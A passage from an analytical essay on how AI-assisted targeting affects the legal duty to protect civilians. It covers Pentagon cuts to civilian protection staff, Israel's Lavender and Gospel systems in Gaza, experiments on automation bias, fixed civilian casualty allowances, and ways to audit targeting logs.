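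Military commanders had opposed abolishing the civilian protection programme. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that Hegseth offered commanders three options in early 2025, from a 65 percent staff cut to complete elimination. Nine chose the smallest cut, and two rejected all three options. Central Command wanted to keep its full staff of 16 and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

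By August 2026, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. The next month, it sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group that the United States had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

The centre still did some technical work in 2025. It developed a map layer in the Maven Smart System that shows the civilian environment, and an AI assistant that helps staff analyse such information. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent. The Department of War gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell whether the faster checks were as good as the slow ones. The map layer could help planners before an attack, but it does not record what happened afterwards.

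The loss of the database and staff mattered during the war with Iran. According to Just Security, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports and had matched only the Minab school to an American strike. In May, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions, Cooper knew of one active civilian casualty investigation.

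Software could compare 40 sites with 13,629 munitions in seconds, but only if someone maintained a complete record of impact points. This could save much of the effort of matching reports with strikes. People would still have to deal with vague locations, weapons that missed their targets and damage from nearby explosions. They would also have to interview witnesses, which is difficult for one person working alone.

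The official count for 2025 also looks low. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians, not counting its strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in that year's Yemen campaign alone. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, concludes that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims.

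### Who may read the record

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some records secret. If an enemy learned that a weapon turns away when it detects more than three people, the enemy could keep four people beside every launcher. Logs can also reveal informants or how much detail a satellite can capture. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the age of an image used in an attack two years ago, and weaker still for a table of predicted and actual deaths that names no places.

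Secrecy can also prevent a military from learning from its own record, as with the withheld findings on Minab. The centre's study of the Yemen campaign is classified, and only department staff can access its library of guidance, so outside researchers cannot check whether the lessons in either match the evidence.

An inspector with a security clearance could read the logs without making them public. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of Southern Command's targeting process in May 2026, and this kind of inquiry could examine complete records. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and officials may disagree and continue as before, as the response to the report on civilian harm shows. Congressional committees can attach conditions to funding, but they would need staff who can interpret the logs.

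A log can also protect the institution more than civilians. If officers choose "operational necessity" from a menu 500 times, the military can claim that it documented every override, while an auditor learns almost nothing. Wes Bryant, the former assessments chief, made a similar complaint about the centre itself, telling The Intercept that the Pentagon kept part of it open mostly so it could say it was following the law. Auditors could detect empty reasons by checking whether officers opened the target file and how often they used the same words. They could also compare the reasons with other records, which might show that a supposedly urgent target had stood in the same place for months.

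Selective release of logs would be hard for the public to detect. Suppose the logs of 60 out of 100 disputed attacks show adequate precautions and the other 40 do not. If the military publishes 30 logs, all from the first 60, the public gets a false picture even though every log is genuine. An outside body could prevent this by choosing at random which logs the military must release, with redactions where necessary. Setting a fixed date for releasing the rest would also help.

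The military could also alter or omit records. To make alterations detectable, the software can add to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If the military sends the latest code to an inspector every evening, it cannot later rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch. The inspector can hold the codes without seeing the entries. The codes would not expose an attack that nobody logged, but the inspector could compare the number of weapons logged as used with the number missing from the stores.

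People may write less in a file if they expect investigators to read it. An analyst who fears blame might mention a doubt by telephone instead of recording it, and a planner might avoid calculating a safer option that the commander is unlikely to choose. The software could calculate a standard set of options for every target, so that nobody has to decide whether to create evidence that a safer option existed. The military could also promise not to punish people for recording honest doubts, while still investigating those who ignored them.

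Independent monitors would gain most from a few facts about each strike, such as its time, place, weapon and predicted harm. They could compare these with names and witness accounts that the military does not have, then ask for the full logs of the strikes where the two differ most. They now have to send their evidence to offices that may not be able to use it. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Southern Command had no way to handle the reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the centre whose staff it had cut to nine people.

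## How automation can weaken the duty without any change in the law

A force can keep Article 57 unchanged in its manual and still take less care to follow it. Analysts might spend less time on each target because the software has already proposed it, or officers might continue using a limit on civilian deaths that nobody has reconsidered for months. Such changes don't require amending the treaty, and the people involved may not notice them.

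Much of the evidence comes from Gaza, where the Israeli army has used software to propose targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Two of the army's systems have become well known. The Gospel proposes buildings and other sites that militants supposedly use. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military says both are decision-support systems because an officer approves each target.

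In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used such systems in the war. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to check that the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house.

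The military rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and staff assess the expected harm of each strike individually. It denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

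Later reporting casts doubt on the last denial. In December 2024, The Washington Post published an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them described Lavender as a program that estimates how likely a person is to be a militant. They said that frequent changes of phone number or membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score. The newspaper reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, which is less extreme than Abraham's account. But its sources also said that the army had reduced the required human-derived evidence from two pieces to one, and at times required only that the target was male. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work," one said. The two accounts may describe different units, weeks and ranks of target.

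Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, presented testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham made the film with Rachel Szor, so it is not fully independent of his 2024 article. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. An interview in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* gave the opposing view that the army uses AI to assess and reduce harm to civilians.

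RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. There is now good evidence that the scoring exists, but it is still unknown how often officers attacked on a score alone and how many people died because a score was wrong.

### More targets and less time for each

If a program proposes targets faster than people can check them, a commander who wants to attack them all has to accept shorter checks. Before the Israeli army had the Gospel, a system which proposes targets, its analysts produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said the system produced 100 a day. By 10 November 2023, the army reported it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to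 wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026).

However, a shortage of hours does not fully explain a 20-second check. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 hours for the roughly 430 targets attacked daily, or more than five hours per target. They also had other work and reviewed proposals that the army never attacked, but a fifth of their time would still have allowed over an hour per attacked target. B. said he handled dozens of names a day, and sixty 20-second checks take 20 minutes.

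Pressure from superiors explains more. B. recalled them shouting for more targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, the army lowered the threshold.

The best reply to the worry about speed is that software also saves time, which a commander can spend on checking. One former officer told The Washington Post that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. If software cut the preparation of a target from ten hours to one, a team with 1,000 working hours a week could prepare the same 100 targets as before and have 900 hours left for checking them.

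| Commander's choice | Targets per week | Checking time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 83 | 2 hours |
| Keep the number of targets the same | 83 | 11 hours |
| Keep the checking time the same | 333 | 2 hours |
| Aim for 900 targets | 900 | 7 minutes |

The same program can make the checks more than five times as long or cut them to a few minutes. According to RUSI's analysis, the Israeli army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

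### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a program more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who nearly always sees correct proposals has little reason to keep looking for a wrong one. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Accidents are a poor guide to how common automation bias is, because accounts of them can disagree about the machine's output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) treats this as automation bias, because the ship's combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026), the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its answer. Experiments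 avoid this problem because the researchers know what the machine's output was.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated a drone mission, one in a laboratory with 135 participants and one online with 423. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the pictures. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41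 percent online.

Some of this deference would have spared people, because participants changed "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 young people in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust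 in AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is about what it would be if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as rejecting good advice.

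The two studies' results probably differ so much because Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's could not see the symbol again. This suggests that a reviewer who can examine the intelligence behind a proposal will defer less than one who sees only a name and a score. Under the procedure B. described, a reviewer could confirm that a voice was male but had no quick way to tell whether the man was a militant.

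Training may reduce undue deference to automated systems, but a small amount might not. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 people, in which those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with some knowledge of AI tended to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most knowledge.

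People may also resist a machine's moral advice more than its identification of a target. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's understanding. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None reported following the robot's advice blindly, though people may not notice when they defer. People can also keep making a biased AI's mistakes after they stop using it, as participants did in three non-military experiments described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*.

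Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the software was consistently accurate. Better software can still reduce the total number of mistakes, unless the force uses it to attack far more often. Suppose an old program makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and alert reviewers catch 60, so the force makes 40 mistaken attacks. A new program makes 5,000 proposals, and only 2 percent are wrong. That is again 100 wrong proposals, but the reviewers have grown complacent and catch 10. The share of attacks that are mistaken falls from about 4 percent to 2 percent, while the number of mistaken attacks rises from 40 to 90.

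### An allowance that nobody weighs again

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Earlier, it had allowed none for targets of that rank. The Washington Post cites similar figures from The New York Times and the Israeli group Breaking the Silence.

A fixed allowance saves time because nobody has to weigh each case. But the proportionality rule requires judging the advantage of each attack, and killing one junior militant may bring very little. If the form or the program accepts up to 15 expected civilian deaths, an attack expected to kill 14 may go ahead without anyone asking what it would achieve. The limit also applies to each attack separately, so 1,000 such attacks could kill 14,000 civilians without any of them exceeding it. The military denies that it approved civilian harm by category.

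According to B., commanders changed the allowance over time. It was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, which made it hard to bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Later it rose again. These changes are evidence that the software did not fix the allowance, and they show that a low default can protect people. But commanders were changing one number for all junior targets rather than judging individual attacks.

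Settings inside a harm estimate are easier to overlook. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to use a program in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated how many people were in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that estimate by the number of residents. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building got a green light and the case could go to a commander.

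Suppose a district has ten buildings with 100 residents each, and 200 people have stayed. The program calculates that 20 percent of residents remain and shows green for all ten buildings. But if the 200 have gathered in two buildings for safety, those two are full. The program would also miss anyone without a working phone. A commander who saw only the green light would not know that someone had set the threshold at 25 percent, or why.

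Forces need some defaults, because planners cannot reconsider every assumption for every attack. But forces could make an officer responsible for each default and give it an expiry date. The officer responsible for the 25 percent threshold, for example, would have to renew it every week and explain why it still made sense.

### Everyone trusts another step

When several people handle a target, each may check less because the others are also checking. According to The Washington Post, reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew which it was. So a commander could believe an analyst had investigated a man when the analyst had only accepted the algorithm's score. Some American staff reportedly made a similar assumption about Maven before the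 Minab strike.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and three people review each one. If each reviewer independently catches 80 percent of the errors that reach them, about one error remains. If each reviewer relaxes because of the other two and catches only 20 percent, about 51 remain, although the file contains the same three signatures.

In Gaza, much of the trust seems to have rested on the sample in which Lavender was 90 percent accurate. Even if the sample was sound, that figure applied only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 90 percent of them are militants, so 1,000 are not. The army then lowers the threshold and adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60 percent are militants. The list contains 5,000 people who are not militants, and its accuracy has fallen to 75 percent, but officers may still assume it is 90 percent.

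The definition of a militant could also change. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, some of the people they counted as correctly identified were civilians.

The usual defence is that armies have to divide up work and a commander may rely on a competent analyst. Israeli procedure also required a senior officer and a military lawyer to validate a target before it entered the target bank. Relying on earlier work is reasonable if each person knows what the previous one did. For example, an analyst could record when signing that they read two intercepted messages, so that the next reviewer would know that nobody had confirmed whose phone it was.

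### When the quick check sets the standard

Whether a precaution is feasible depends on the circumstances of an attack, and software changes those circumstances. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that fast operations may gradually change what lawyers and commanders accept as a feasible precaution or a reasonable mistake. A check that takes an hour looks ordinary when a force attacks ten targets a day. After a year of attacking hundreds a day, officers may regard the same check as impractical, and lawyers who judge them by normal military practice may agree.

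The soldier who described the green light thought that, without AI, the army might have telephoned people to check whether they were home, which he considered more accurate but much slower. Israel had telephoned residents in earlier wars to warn them, so the option was familiar.

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the Iran war and hoped to generate up to 1,000 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute check of each target would require 333 people working continuously. A commander with 30 analysts could truthfully say that they cannot check every target this way. But if the attacker's choice of pace settled what is feasible, a force could escape almost any precaution by attacking faster. A better reading of the duty would treat the pace as a choice that also needs a military justification, such as the need to stop missiles that are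 about to launch, rather than the mere ability to produce a longer list of targets.

The same tools could also raise the standard, as faster images would. If software can telephone 1,000 flats in several minutes, calling is no longer slow. The effect depends largely on whether investigators compare a commander's actions with what other commanders usually do or with what the available equipment made possible.

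### The case for blaming commanders

Crootof argues that mistaken strikes result from how institutions select targets. In October 2015, an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul strike killed ten. Neither strike followed from an AI recommendation. In her view, AI can magnify such errors, but good design can limit most of the problems if the institution is willing. She cites the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian protection staff as a sign that it is not.

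Much of what happened in Gaza also resulted from policies that people chose and the software did not require. According to Abraham's sources, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target regardless of rank, to attack these men at home, and to use unguided bombs on junior members because guided bombs were scarce and expensive. One source said it also destroyed evacuated high-rises for "deterrence".

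There was pressure for more strikes from the start of the war. Ben Daniel cites a later account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet exchange about 48 hours in. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he answered, "I don't care about targets." Ben Daniel concludes that AI then supplied the means for mass killing. The exchange can also suggest that AI was not needed for it, because a leader who did not care about targets might have ordered heavy bombing without any.

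As Kahn and colleagues point out, an officer who adopts a list because of an order is not showing automation bias, and they blame such cases on the people who write the procedures. They also write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their source is the Washington Post investigation, which supports the second point better than the first. It gives a review time of three minutes, compared with 20 seconds in the early reports, but it also describes attacks with no corroboration.

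B. also defended the software by saying that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument deserves some weight, since unaided judgement in October 2023 might have been worse. But it does not justify skipping the check, because a calm second reviewer would also have corrected for a colleague's grief.

On the available evidence, orders explain more of the harm in Gaza than deference does. But the army could hardly have carried out some of those orders by hand. According to B., Israel did not routinely track junior militants before the war and did not know who they were. Attacking tens of thousands of them at home would have been very hard without one program to name them and another to report when they got there.

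### What would tell the two accounts apart

A record that a person approved every attack would not settle whether automation had weakened the duty. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The time reviewers spend and the errors they catch are more informative, especially when only the software or only the orders change.

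| Observation | If the software weakens checks | If orders explain the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review time after a force adopts the software under unchanged orders | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Share of planted false targets that reviewers reject, under unchanged orders | Falls as they grow used to the software | Stays about the same |
| Review quality when orders become stricter but the software stays | Remains poor | Recovers |
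| Review time under equal pressure for targets, without the software | Holds up better | Falls just as far |

If reviewers used to reject 10 percent of proposals and now reject 2 percent, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have become less careful. To find out which, a second team could recheck 100 approved files against the original intelligence, without seeing the program's score. If 10 percent of proposals are still wrong, the team should find about eight bad files. If the software has improved and reviewers are as careful as before, the team should find almost none.

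Some testimony from Gaza fits these tests. Attacks became harder when commanders lowered the allowance to five, although the software stayed the same, which points to orders. So does the timing of the shorter checks, because officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until the army approved its lists. But B. said that the brief check became the protocol after the army saw that Lavender was "getting it right" most of the time, so the commanders who changed the orders may themselves have been deferring to the machine.

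The Israeli army could test this with its logs, if it kept them. It does not appear to have published review times or rejection rates. Publishing monthly figures for both, broken down by junior and senior targets, would do very little to help an enemy avoid an attack.
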